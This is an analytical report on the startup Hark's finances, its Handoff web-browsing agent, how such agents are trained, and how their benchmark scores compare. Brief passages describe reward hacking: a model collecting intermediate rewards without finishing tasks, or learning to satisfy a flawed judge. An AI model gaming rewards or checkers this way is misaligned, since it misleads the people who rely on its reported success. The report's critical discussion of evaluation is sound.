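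At the median price of $5.45 an hour, the example run's 8.64 million chip-hours would cost about $47 million. A B200 probably costs more than the median, because Sarı groups it with other recent chips, including a much cheaper one made for gaming PCs. Spheron's *NVIDIA B200 Price 2026* (2026) lists the company's own rate as $10.17 an hour in mid-November and Amazon's as about $14.24 in June. At those rates, the run would cost $88 million or $123 million. These prices are for renting without a commitment. Hark presumably has a longer contract at a lower rate, which it signed before the latest increases.

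Buying the cluster would have cost much more upfront. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the Denton site at $9.9 billion and of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, which works out to $32,000 to $39,000 per H100-equivalent. At those rates, a site with 4,000 B200s would cost roughly $290 million to $360 million. Adcock's $100 million couldn't have covered that, so Hark most likely rents the chips or bought them on credit.

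Renting 4,000 chips at $5.45 an hour each would have cost about $16 million a month, which would also have used up the original $100 million in little over six months, before salaries. Jobbi wrote in the spring that Adcock could work to his own timetable, without pressure from outside investors, because he was paying for Hark himself. That freedom couldn't have lasted once Hark had signed for thousands of B200s, because it then needed either a product that sold quickly or somebody else's money.

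Hark could still have trained useful models before the round, because small ones are cheap. By the same rule of thumb, a speech model with 5 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens needs 1.5 × 10^23 operations, or about half a day on the assumed cluster. Most of the money would go to collecting good recordings and to the attempts before the final run. Hark could also have trained a large general model, but one full run would have used at least half of Adcock's money, and the company might have struggled to survive a failed run.

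The Series A removes that danger, but Hark still can't match the largest labs' computing capacity. If it spent all $700 million on capacity at Denton's cost per chip, it would get the equivalent of about 7,900 B200s, or 7% of that site. Hark has a better chance if it specializes or starts from another developer's pre-trained model.

### What is left for devices

According to SiliconANGLE, Hark planned to spend the new money on hardware engineers, AI researchers and designers, and on better training infrastructure. Manufacturing isn't on that list, although Hark said in its announcement that the money would also speed up its hardware work.

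By a rough estimate, the Series A could pay for two years of chips and staff, with about $150 million left over. Renting 4,000 chips for a year at $5.45 an hour each costs $191 million. If Hark grew to 170 people, staff would add $85 million a year, assuming each person cost $500,000 in cash, which may be low for AI researchers. Two years of both would cost $552 million. At Spheron's price for the chips, two years of computing alone would use up the entire round.

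With $150 million, Hark could launch a first device on a modest scale. If each device cost $200 to make, half a million would tie up $100 million before the first sale, and the remaining $50 million would have to cover factory tooling, testing, shipping and returns. Hark could use income from the first batch to pay for the next, but only if the first batch sells. Any expansion of the cluster would also come out of the $150 million, so Hark can't both compete with the largest models and prepare for a mass-market launch on this round.

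Running a model costs money every time someone uses it, so Hark's expenses would grow as more people used its products. SiliconANGLE warns that this could become prohibitive if many people buy Hark's devices and the models run in the cloud. One chip rented at $5.45 an hour costs about $48,000 a year. If it could serve 200 people, each would cost Hark $240 a year, and an assistant that listens and watches all day would need far more computing than a chatbot that answers a few questions. SiliconANGLE suggests that Hark may therefore build smaller models that run on the device. Google's Gemma 3n, which has 6 billion parameters but uses only some at a time, already does this. Running models on the device would require a better chip and battery, which would move part of the cost from Hark's cloud bill to the price customers pay.

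Time may be the most valuable thing the money buys. *Hark Raises $700M Series A at $6B* argues that the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit r1 failed because the models weren't good enough when the hardware was ready, and the companies lacked the money or time to wait for better ones. Hark can afford to wait, and its May announcement gave it more room to do so by saying only that devices would follow the software, whereas in March it had promised them "soon after."

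### Raising more money after the autumn

Hark has announced no further funding since May and has published no revenue figures. On the budget above, it wouldn't urgently need another round until 2028. But startups try to raise money well before they run out, and a device launch or a larger cluster would use up Hark's money sooner.

Market conditions have worsened since Hark's May round. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI spending and what it would earn. The fall doesn't reduce the $700 million Hark raised, and private valuations don't change daily, but the next investors will compare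 Hark with companies whose shares have fallen. If Hark raised another $700 million at a pre-money value of $6 billion, it would give up 10.4% of the company. At $3 billion it would give up 18.9%, and its employees' shares would have lost half their value.

Hark is more exposed to such a slump than a typical startup because four of its shareholders are chip makers. The companies best placed to sell it scarce chips are among those whose shares are likely to fall when investors lose faith in AI, and companies can easily cut back their venture arms in a bad year. A slump would normally make computing cheaper, but as of early November the newest chips still rented for more than twice what they had cost two years earlier.

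## Handoff, August 2026: how the web-browsing agent works

Hark announced Handoff, its web-browsing agent, on 5 August 2026. Its examples included ordering dinner on DoorDash, booking flights on United or Delta, and messaging job candidates on LinkedIn. In March, Hark had planned for its first model to focus on speech and memory. But in the August release, Hark (2026) said it had spent "the better part of a year" on these browser skills, so that work must have started at about the same time as the company.

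Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and several startups had agents that browse the web before Handoff. Hark promoted Handoff mainly on its test scores, speed and price.

### One order from start to finish

In a demonstration two months later, Abidur Chowdhury asked Handoff for a McDonald's Filet-O-Fish, delivered by DoorDash. *This Startup Led by an Ex-Apple Designer Thinks a GUI for AI* (Wong, 2026), the best account of Handoff at work, describes how it started a computer in the cloud, clicked through DoorDash's website for several minutes and left Chowdhury only the payment to confirm.

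Chowdhury didn't mention a branch, an address or a tip, so the agent has to find these in his DoorDash account or in Hark's memory of him, or ask him. Adcock used a vaguer request in his August video, a bouquet of particular flowers plus "some of the florist's choice", so the agent has to recognize that part of the order is fixed and part is open. Mehta noted in *Hark previews its browser use agent for completing tasks* that the video showed only part of the process, so it is weak evidence that Handoff got the bouquet right.

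Handoff then starts a virtual computer, software on a data-center server that behaves like a separate machine. According to VentureBeat's *AI startup Hark unveils first product*, each virtual computer has its own browser and file system, and users can connect their existing accounts to it. The file system lets the agent move files between sites, for example by downloading a hotel receipt and uploading it to an expenses page. Because the work doesn't run on the user's laptop, they can close it while the agent continues. The agent can also open several browsers at once. Chowdhury's example was finding a dentist who takes the right insurance, offers the right treatment and has a free appointment, which might otherwise mean reading ten badly made websites one after another.

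Once DoorDash's page has loaded, the model needs a description of it. Mehta reports that Handoff uses both the website's structure and visual data. The structure is the browser's internal outline of the page, called the document object model (DOM), which lists each heading, box and button with its text. The visual data is presumably a screenshot.

Using only the DOM or only a screenshot would cause problems. The DOM gives a button's exact wording, even if the button is off screen, but it can be enormous, and it may reveal little about an airline's seat map if the site draws the map as a single picture. A screenshot shows the seat map and a cookie notice covering the "Continue" button, but it leaves out whatever isn't visible. *StateAct*, a July 2026 paper on computer-use agents, calls a screenshot a "lossy rendering" of what the program holds, because different states can produce the same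 pixels. For example, two carts can look identical on screen when one has an unwanted extra further down.

The model then repeats the cycle of actions and new pages from the earlier restaurant booking. An order like Chowdhury's might take a few dozen cycles, with steps such as entering the address, choosing the branch, finding the sandwich, declining the fries and opening the cart.

The agent also checks its last action mainly by looking at the new page. If it clicked "Add to cart" and the cart still shows zero items, the click failed and it can try again. Retrying becomes risky near the end of an order. If the page freezes just after the agent clicks "Place order", the order may or may not have gone through, and a second click could place a duplicate. A careful agent would check the list of past orders before trying again.

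In the demonstration, Handoff came back to Chowdhury before that point, with the cart full and the payment pending. Wong told him that opening the DoorDash app and ordering the sandwich himself would have been quicker. Chowdhury replied that he had spent the time talking to Wong while Handoff worked. That is a fair answer, but only if the agent rarely interrupts. A user who gives one confirmation after five minutes has gained nearly all of that time, while one who has to answer a question every forty seconds might as well do the job herself.

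### Why Handoff clicks

Software normally places orders with other software in a much simpler way, through an application programming interface, or API, which is a fixed set of requests that a service can let other programs send it. A restaurant's API might accept a message with a date, a time and a number of guests, and send back either a confirmation number or an error. The exchange takes perhaps a second, and a redesign of the website doesn't affect it because the program doesn't have to find a button.

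Hark says Handoff clicks through websites because few of them offer an API. Mehta reports the company's claim that Handoff can easily use sites with no official API, including Target, Walmart, OpenTable and LinkedIn. VentureBeat more carefully says that few websites have a *publicly accessible* API. LinkedIn, for example, has official APIs but reserves most of them for approved partners. A startup could apply to each company for access, but some would refuse, particularly those that want customers to see their ads and recommendations. Websites have to let ordinary visitors in, so an agent that can use a site the way a visitor does needs no prior agreement, although the site may still try to block it.

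Hark also says that 74.9% of all computer use happens in a browser. The number comes from internal research, and the press release doesn't say whose computers Hark studied or whether it counted hours, sessions or clicks. It is plausible for office workers, who now do their email, documents and meetings in browser tabs. However, it is a poor measure of how much work Handoff could take over, because it includes activities like watching videos, which people don't want an agent to do for them. The figure supports starting with the browser rather than desktop programs, but it is irrelevant to the choice between clicking and APIs.

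*StateAct* offers some evidence against relying on clicks. Its main agent writes code that reads and changes files, page structure and application data directly, and passes a subgoal to a separate clicking agent only when it has to. It needed the clicking agent on 28 of 108 tasks, and for 1.1% of its steps. Code is exact, and a few lines can change a hundred spreadsheet rows, which would otherwise take hundreds of clicks.

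But that method works best where the agent has direct access to the data, such as files on its own machine. An agent shopping at Target can read the page that Target sends to its browser, but it can't open Target's stock database or write an order into it. Clicking is probably unavoidable for many of the important steps in the errands Hark advertises. The best design would likely use an API where one exists, code for files and long pages, and clicks for the rest. For example, an assistant with API access to a user's calendar has no good reason to look up Friday's events on the calendar's website.

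### How a model learns to use websites

Handoff runs on a post-trained model. For web agents, post-training usually has two stages.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from recorded examples. Each example pairs a request and a page with the action that a competent person or a stronger model took next. *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group, divides these examples by skill into planning the task, locating the right item on the page, and acting on it. The division makes sense because a model can fail at one skill while succeeding at another. For example, it may correctly plan to change the delivery date but click the wrong date on the calendar.

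Guo and colleagues say they went beyond recorded examples because these don't prepare the model for changes on live sites or for its own mistakes. A recording is fixed, but a live site changes its layout, runs out of stock, loads slowly or covers the page with a discount offer. Even a model that imitates the expert very well has no example to follow once a mistake takes it to a page the expert never saw.

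The second stage, reinforcement learning, lets the model try tasks itself and rewards it for finishing them. *OpAgent* does this on live websites, so the model encounters pop-ups and the consequences of its own errors during training.

An invented example shows how a reward given only at the end of a task can change a choice made near the beginning. The task is to order flowers for Friday. The shop's page has an "Add to cart" button and a delivery calendar, which is set to tomorrow. After fine-tuning, the model clicks "Add to cart" first in 70% of its attempts and opens the calendar first in 30%. When it adds the flowers first, it usually leaves the date unchanged, and only 10% of those attempts succeed. When it opens the calendar first, 80% succeed.

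In 100 attempts, the model adds to the cart first 70 times and succeeds 7 times. It opens the calendar first 30 times and succeeds 24 times. The simplest way to use these results is to throw away the failures and fine-tune the model on the 31 successes. Since 24 of the 31 began with the calendar, a model that imitated them perfectly would open the calendar first about 77% of the time, up from 30%.

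Reinforcement learning normally uses the failures as well. A common method compares each attempt with the average. Here the average success rate is 0.31, so a success scores 1 − 0.31 = +0.69 and a failure scores 0 − 0.31 = −0.31. The totals for the two opening moves are:

Calendar first: 24 × 0.69 − 6 × 0.31 = +14.7

Cart first: 7 × 0.69 − 63 × 0.31 = −14.7

Training raises the model's preference for the calendar and lowers its preference for the cart in proportion to these totals. How far it moves each time depends on a setting called the step size. In a toy model with one adjustable number for each of the two actions, and a step size of 2 applied to the average score per attempt, the odds of opening the calendar first rise by a factor of e^0.588, or about 1.8, after the first round. Repeating the calculation gives:

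| Rounds of training | Opens the calendar first | Orders completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 31% |
| 1 | 44% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 75% | 62% |

The model became more likely to choose the calendar because orders that began there tended to arrive on Friday, so nobody had to label the calendar as the right choice.

In a real task, one reward has to cover dozens of actions. If the model scrolls pointlessly while placing a successful order, the scrolling gets credit too. This mostly cancels out because pointless scrolling is just as common in failures, but only over many attempts. Some developers therefore add smaller rewards for progress along the way, at the risk that the model learns to collect those and never finishes the task.

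The result also depends on what counts as finishing the task. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing agents by standardized criteria based on task success, and a developer needs equally clear criteria for training. If the checker in the flower example looked only for a page reading "Thank you for your order", flowers that arrived on Thursday would count as a success. Training would then not reward the model for opening the calendar, and the model might learn to skip it because the task takes fewer steps that way.

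Purchases are also hard to practice, because a company can't send a florist 100,000 real orders. It can stop each attempt at the payment page, but then the agent never practices the last and most delicate step. Or it can build copies of shops, but these don't change or break the way live sites do. VentureBeat reports that Hark hadn't specified its training data when it announced Handoff. Hark says the agent can work out websites it has never encountered. Training on a wide range of sites would help with that, but it's unknown how wide a range Hark used.

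### The unnamed base model

Hark hadn't said in August which model it started from either, according to VentureBeat, and it doesn't appear to have said since. Fully post-training a model requires access to its parameters, so Hark most likely used an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, or licensed a model privately. It could have pre-trained the model itself, but that seems unlikely because Mehta says the company plans to "pre-train later this year".

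It is normal for a developer to build on another developer's model and say which one. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) introduced a model for office work in October and named its base, the open model GLM-5.3 Flash, in the second sentence. It also tested both models, so readers can see that the company's own training raised scores by an average of 4.1 points over six benchmarks and cut token use by 6.5%. That is a useful gain, but most of Ultramarine's ability clearly came from the base model.

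Nobody outside Hark can do the same subtraction for Handoff, so a high test score doesn't show how much Hark contributed. If the base model already browsed well, Hark's contribution may be a modest improvement and a good harness. If it browsed badly, Hark has done something impressive in under a year with a small team. Knowing the base model would also help users anticipate Handoff's weaknesses, since a post-trained model tends to keep many of those in its base.

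Hark says it post-trains first because this lets it improve its data pipeline, training infrastructure and techniques more quickly. This is convincing because a post-training run is far shorter than a pre-training run, so the team can find a flaw in the data, fix it and try again sooner. On the assumptions used earlier for Hark's cluster, one large pre-training run would occupy 4,000 chips for 90 days, and a flaw might not show until near the end. The team can also keep most of what it builds, because the practice tasks and the software that checks them will work with whatever model comes next.

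Mid-training would let Hark change a borrowed model more deeply without that expense. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* describes a method that adds two stages between ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning. In the first, the model trains on about 200 billion tokens of material that shows planning and multi-step reasoning, in passages of up to 32,000 tokens. In the second, it trains on about 100 billion more, in passages of up to 128,000 tokens, to learn to sustain a plan through a long task. The longer passages are relevant to browsing because an agent that has visited fifteen pages has a long history to track.

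This takes surprisingly little computing. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training a model of 100 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, or roughly 14 hours on the same assumed cluster. Producing the material is harder because the web contains very few written records of someone working through a task click by click. The paper describes generating much of it artificially, and one of its techniques uses no outside supervision or live tools.

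Mid-training still wouldn't make someone else's model Hark's own. In its May funding announcement, Hark said it was building foundation models, software, hardware and new interfaces "together from the start". On any ordinary reading, that wasn't true of the model behind Handoff in August, because someone else had finished that model before Hark started working on it. Hark may have trained smaller models from scratch, perhaps for speech, but it hasn't said that it trained this one from scratch.

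The schedule has also slipped, or at least lengthened. In March, Hark said the Nvidia chips due in April were for both pre-training and post-training. In August, it was still planning pre-training for later in the year. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have announced a start. If a 90-day run began on 5 December, it would end in early March 2027, and Hark would then have to post-train the model before anyone could use it. A smaller model would take less time. Hark's own first large model is unlikely to reach users before spring 2027 unless the company has already started a run without announcing it. That is quite possible, since Hark began in secret.

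Even the base model behind Handoff probably came from outside Hark. That matters little to someone ordering dinner, but it further weakens Adcock's claim that personal AI needs the whole stack built together.

### Does it predict actions or words?

Hark says the model behind Handoff can predict the next action, such as a click or a keystroke at a particular place on the screen, whereas large language models predict the next token.

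Taken literally, predicting the next action differs little from predicting the next token, because most computer-use agents are built on language models that write their actions as text. To click a button 412 pixels from the left of the screen and 318 from the top, the model writes something like "click(412, 318)", and the harness turns that into a click. If that text is eight tokens long, the probability of the action is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the eighth. A model that predicts the next token well enough therefore predicts the next action too.

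Still, Hark could mean something real by it. One of a few possibilities is the form of the output. Engineers can give a model a separate part that produces a screen position in a single step, without spelling out the digits. This also fixes a problem with ordinary fine-tuning. If the person in the recorded example clicked at 412 and the button runs from 380 to 450, then 413 is just as good. But training on digits treats 413 as a wrong answer, much like 900, which is on the other side of the page. A model that predicts positions can learn that small differences are fine. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it rewards the result, and clicks at 412 and 413 both put the flowers in the cart.

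Another possibility is that the model acts without writing out its reasoning first. Many agents write a short paragraph before each click about what they see and what they intend to do. If that paragraph takes 150 tokens, the action takes 10, and the model writes 100 tokens a second, each step needs 1.6 seconds of writing, compared with 0.1 seconds for the action alone. Over 40 steps, the difference is a minute. That could help to explain why Hark says Handoff is faster than its rivals, although a smaller model would have the same effect. The drawback is that some steps require reasoning, such as choosing between two flights with different baggage rules.

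Hark hadn't done its pre-training when it made the claim, so the model it announced in August can't fit the most ambitious reading, which is that Hark pre-trained a model on recordings of people using computers. Hark could train such a model, which would learn to predict what a person does next on a given screen, as a language model learns to predict the next word. It might learn things about software that no amount of text could teach.

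Hark's press release says it can offer Handoff at less than a tenth of the "token price" of competing models, so Hark measures the model's work in tokens, as everyone else does. This is only a small clue to how Handoff works, because the tokens could be mostly the pages the model reads, and a special component could still handle clicks. But Hark also started with a base model that somebody had already pre-trained, and together these facts make an ordinary language model with extra training the most likely explanation. "Predicts the next action" would then describe what Hark trained the model to do, and would apply equally to every competing browser agent.

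Hark could settle the matter by publishing what the model outputs for a single click. A better test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one to write its actions as text and the other using Hark's method, and run both on the same websites.

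## How well Handoff performs in tests

Handoff completed 97.7% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test of web-browsing agents on live websites. That score put it first on the official leaderboard in August 2026, and it is still first in the copy of the rankings in Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. Handoff did much worse on WebTailBench, another public test, where it failed almost a third of the tasks and finished behind a model from OpenAI.

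### How Online-Mind2Web works

Researchers at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley built Online-Mind2Web because they thought earlier tests overstated web agents' abilities. To check WebVoyager, the most widely used of those tests, they wrote a deliberately simple agent that ran a Google search and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web (Xue, Qi and colleagues, *An Illusion of Progress?*, 2025).

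The new test has 300 tasks on 136 websites. The researchers checked 650 tasks from an older collection and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. They kept 167 of the original tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related test and wrote 75 new ones. One example in Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* is finding full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. A task is easy if a person needs at most five steps, medium if it takes six to ten, and hard if it takes more. The agent starts on a specified site and may not use Google instead. At least two people examine its actions and screenshots, and a third settles any disagreement. In 2025, OpenAI's Operator scored highest of the six agents tested, at 61.3%, and four others scored around 30%.

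The researchers left out sites protected by CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep software out, so the score doesn't reflect how often a site would block the agent. Purchases are also hard to include in tests on live sites, just as they are in training. In Microsoft's *Fara1.5* project, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues used imitation websites for tasks that need a login or an irreversible action. Handoff's 97.7% is therefore probably better evidence that it can find the right flight than that it can buy the ticket.

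The data company Careerflow now does the human judging for OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State team that runs the leaderboard. Kohli (2026) announced the change on 1 July in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*, so Careerflow's reviewers presumably judged Handoff. Each developer runs its own agent and submits the recordings. Several reviewers judge each recording, and a further check resolves disagreements. Careerflow charges $3,500 for the full set and donates part of the fee to the Ohio State group, so both benefit from more submissions, though not obviously from higher scores.

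Repeated attempts are a bigger concern, because Careerflow also reviews later submissions at $10 per run. If a developer could retry only its failed tasks, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would reach about 99% after retrying each failure once. There is no sign that Hark did this, but the score would be easier to interpret if Hark said how many attempts it made.

### A lead of one task

Handoff's closest rival is Navigator n1.5, from the startup Yutori. ACT-2, an agent from the company Enhans that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, is third.

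| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 97.7% | 7 |
| Navigator n1.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 8 |
| ACT-2 with GPT-5.4 | – | – | – | 92.7% | 22 |

Careerflow's copy of the rankings gives ACT-2 only 57.3%, but this is apparently an error, because the row repeats the scores of Enhans's older agent, ACT-1.

Handoff succeeded on 293 tasks and Navigator on 292, a difference so small that chance could easily have reversed the order. The 95% confidence intervals are 95.3% to 98.9% for Handoff and 94.8% to 98.6% for Navigator, calculated by the Wilson method, which works well for success rates close to 100%. ACT-2's 15 additional failures are too many to explain by chance.

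Judging can also change a score by more than one task. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) first reported 94.5% from the company's own evaluation. Careerflow and the Ohio State group later raised the score to 97.3%, a difference of about eight tasks.

All seven of Handoff's failures were on medium tasks. If failures were spread at random among the 300 tasks, this would happen only about 1 time in 200. Hard tasks are longer and would be expected to fail more often, so something other than length probably caused these seven failures, such as an awkward website or an ambiguous instruction.

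Hark's press release called the result the "top-ever score". It is the highest on the official leaderboard, but Blink, another browser agent, reports 100% at all three levels of difficulty. Careerflow says it did the human evaluation behind Blink's result, although Blink doesn't appear in Careerflow's copy of the rankings. In *Online Mind2Web*, Jain (2026) was already promoting Blink's performance in February, six months before Hark's announcement.

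For a user, the remaining failures matter more than the ranking. If someone gives Handoff ten tasks of this kind each week, and each has a 97.7% chance of success, all ten would succeed in 79% of weeks (0.977^10). About a fifth of weeks would therefore include at least one failure, and about 12 of the 520 tasks in a year would fail. At the two ends of the confidence interval, 11% or 38% of weeks would include a failure.

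This calculation treats failures as independent, which they probably aren't. Someone who orders every week from a shop that Handoff can't handle will see it fail every week, while someone who uses other shops may never have a problem. Failures are also harder to deal with when the agent doesn't detect them. If Handoff reports that it couldn't find a table, the user can easily make other plans, but if it books the wrong Friday, the user may not find out until they get to the restaurant.

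### How judges and harnesses change the scores

Hark compared Handoff's score of 97.7 with 92.8 for GPT-5.4 and 84.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). These scores came from different judges. Yutori traces the GPT-5.4 score to OpenAI, which didn't disclose its evaluation method, and the Claude score to the company Browserbase, which used its own automatic judge. ACT-2 is a better comparison, because it also uses GPT-5.4 and the leaderboard's rules require human review. Handoff still scores five points higher than ACT-2.

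WebJudge, the benchmark's automatic judge, uses a language model to list the task's requirements, pick out the relevant screenshots, and decide whether the agent succeeded. Xue and colleagues found that it agreed with people about 85% of the time, and that the success rates it gave were off by 3.8 points on average. That was accurate enough to compare agents that differed by thirty points, but not to tell apart two agents that both score above 95%.

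The gap between human and automatic scores has sometimes been much larger for later agents. Steel.dev lists Yutori's earlier Navigator n1 at 78.7% by human evaluation and 64.7% by WebJudge. Claude 4.5 scored lower with people (55.0%) than with the automatic judge (59.3%), so there is no standard correction. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that WebJudge passed at least 22% of the runs that people had marked as failures, and that the judge used for WebVoyager passed at least 45%.

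The harness can make as much difference as the judge. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton project, tested twelve models on Online-Mind2Web using two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use. GPT-5 completed 42.3% of the tasks with SeeAct and 32.0% with Browser-Use, according to Princeton's leaderboard page, *Online Mind2Web*. That gap is twice Handoff's lead over GPT-5.4 in Hark's comparison.

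Princeton's best result of 42.3% doesn't show that Handoff is more than twice as good as the alternatives. The Princeton models date from 2025, and the group has paused its updates while it works on measuring reliability. The benchmark's dataset page, *Online-Mind2Web*, also records 46 task replacements between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly because tasks no longer worked or sites had added CAPTCHAs. Comparisons are also difficult with newer models. In a more recent Microsoft test, Awadallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in their own harness, and WebJudge gave it 83.4%, more than nine points below OpenAI's number.

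### WebTailBench and Hark's internal test

Hark also published results from two tests that it ran with its own harness and judge:

| Test | Handoff | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebTailBench v2 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 66.9 |
| Hark's internal test | 83.2 | 75.2 | 80.5 |

WebTailBench is a Microsoft test of 609 tasks in eleven categories, including flights, restaurants, property and job searches. Eight categories test a single skill, usually on one website, and the other three involve several steps or sites, such as comparing a product's price across shops. Microsoft released version 2 in May 2026 because many of the original tasks contained dates that had passed. The official judge, the Universal Verifier, uses two language models to score each run against a list of requirements written for that task, according to Microsoft's *Fara-7B* page.

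The Universal Verifier can give an outcome score, which requires the agent to reach the correct final result, and a process score, which gives credit for the right steps. An agent that chose the correct hotel and dates might pass on process even if the site then crashed. On an earlier version of the test, Awadallah and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a process score of 79.6% and an outcome score of 57.4%. With a gap of 22 points, readers need to know which score a company is reporting. Results from Hark's own judge shouldn't be compared with Microsoft's at all.

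On WebTailBench, GPT-5.5 completed about 23 more tasks than Handoff, and Handoff completed about ten more than Opus 4.8. Each model attempted the 609 tasks once. If the results are treated as separate samples, a gap between two models would have to be roughly five percentage points, or about 30 tasks, to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and neither gap is that large. A task-by-task comparison might settle the order, because all three models attempted the same tasks.

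Handoff's failure rate is clearer than its ranking. At a 68.6% success rate, someone who gave it ten such tasks a week would see about three fail, and would have a week without failures only about once a year. Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench both consist of ordinary web errands, so Handoff's success evidently depends heavily on which errands are chosen.

The internal test is weaker evidence, although it may be closer to what Hark's users want. Hark chose the tasks, and they probably resemble the errands it trained Handoff to do. The harness may also favor Handoff if Handoff was trained on its format for pages and clicks and the other models were not. If Hark used the same judge to reward Handoff in training, Handoff may have learned to produce what that judge accepts, including results it wrongly accepts.

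Yutori's results suggest that this is a general problem with companies' own tests. On its Navi-Bench v2, Yutori's Navigator n1.5 came first with 88.0%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.5% and GPT-5.5 at 75.0%. Each company's agent won on the test the company designed. But Hark also published a WebTailBench result in which its agent lost, which it could have left out. That makes deliberate rigging less likely but doesn't remove the unintended advantages.

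Handoff leads Opus 4.8 by 2.7 points on the internal test. For a lead that small to be statistically clear from a single run of each model, the test would need about 1,600 tasks, again treating the two runs as separate samples. An automatic judge also adds some variation, and *VeriCUA* (2026), a paper on judging computer-use agents, recommends reporting how much the judge's verdicts vary from run to run alongside every comparison.

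### Longer projects and newer models

A perfect agent would complete only seven more Online-Mind2Web tasks than Handoff, and Yutori describes the benchmark as essentially solved. Its maintainers plan to revise the simpler tasks once scores get this high.

Other tests are still difficult. TIGER-AI-Lab's *ClawBench* has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, and the top score was 33.3% as of May 2026. MyPCBench is closer to what Hark is selling, because its 184 tasks take place on a computer with a user's history and logged-in accounts. Opus 4.8 ranked first on MyPCBench in July, completing 62.0% of the tasks perfectly, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*. A Handoff score on MyPCBench would be more informative than a further one-point improvement on Online-Mind2Web.

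The hardest of these tests for an assistant may be HandsOffBench, released in December. It has 32 whole projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications. Later stages depend on earlier decisions, so an early mistake can spoil much later work. Chua (2026) reports that the best model fully completed 38.5% of the subtasks with the help of a harness, and that no model finished an entire project. Models also did substantially worse on the same subtasks within a project than in isolation. Handoff could therefore be very good at single tasks, such as finding a hotel, and still be poor at whole projects, such as organizing a trip.

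Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since August, but none of those models appears in Careerflow's copy of the rankings. Hark's comparison was already a little dated when it came out. It used GPT-5.4 for Online-Mind2Web although GPT-5.5 was available, probably because OpenAI hadn't published a score for the newer model. Yutori's list also had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leading a test of desktop computer use on 7 August, two days after Hark's announcement. Handoff's first place is official, but it isn't evidence that Handoff would beat the best models available in December.

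### Is Handoff cheaper and faster?

According to Mehta, Hark's claim of less than a tenth of the token price was relative to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Yutori lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so a tenth would be $0.50 and $3.

How much cheaper Handoff would be depends heavily on the model it is compared with. GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model in Hark's Online-Mind2Web comparison, costs $2.50 per million input tokens, so Handoff's $0.50 would be a fifth of its price. Navigator n1.5, which scored almost the same as Handoff, costs $1.50 for input and $5 for output, so Handoff would be about a third of its price for input and 60% for output. Hark's wording also doesn't make clear whether its figure is the price customers would pay or its own cost of running the model. If it is Hark's own cost, Hark has compared it with other companies' retail prices, which include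 their profit.

Users can't work out what an errand costs from token prices alone, even if those prices are accurate, because agents use different numbers of tokens. In a hypothetical example, a cheap agent charges $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million written. It takes 40 steps, reading 15,000 tokens and writing 100 at each, so the task costs 31 cents. An agent with prices ten times as high takes 12 steps, reading 10,000 tokens and writing 200 at each. It costs 67 cents, about twice as much.

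Failures can make the cheaper agent more expensive overall. If sorting out a failed order takes $5 worth of the user's time, failures cost an average of 40 cents more per task with an agent that fails 10% of the time than with one that fails 2% of the time. That is more than the 36 cents the cheaper agent saved. Handoff would do well on this measure if its real failure rate is near 2%, and much worse if it is near the 31% failure rate on WebTailBench.

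Princeton's results show that token price alone doesn't determine what a task costs. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 for 127 successes, or $1.35 each. The same model in Browser-Use cost $736 for 96 successes, or $7.67 each. Princeton warned in October that some of its reported costs were double the true amount. Even if only the Browser-Use cost was doubled, each success there still cost $3.83, nearly three times as much as in SeeAct.

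Hark's claim to be faster has a similar weakness. VentureBeat reports that Hark claims lower latency than competitors, which usually means a shorter wait for each response, but the total time also depends on the number of steps. An agent that takes 40 steps at two seconds each finishes in 80 seconds, while one that takes 12 steps at four seconds each finishes in 48. In Yutori's demonstrations, letting Navigator work directly on a page's code cut one task from 22 steps to five and cut the time for a long form from two minutes to one. Operator used 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed in 2025, and some difficult ones took it up to 44 minutes.

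The fairest comparison would give every agent the same errands and measure the typical time and total cost per finished task, including the cost of failed attempts. Handoff's sandwich order in October took several minutes, but no rival placed the same order for comparison.

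## Hark Pro, released in October 2026

Hark released Hark Pro on 6 October 2026 for the web, iOS and Android. It combines an assistant, which suggests tasks, and Handoff, which carries them out on websites. Hark Pro is an app that runs on other companies' operating systems, though Wong reports that Hark calls it an "operating system for your life".

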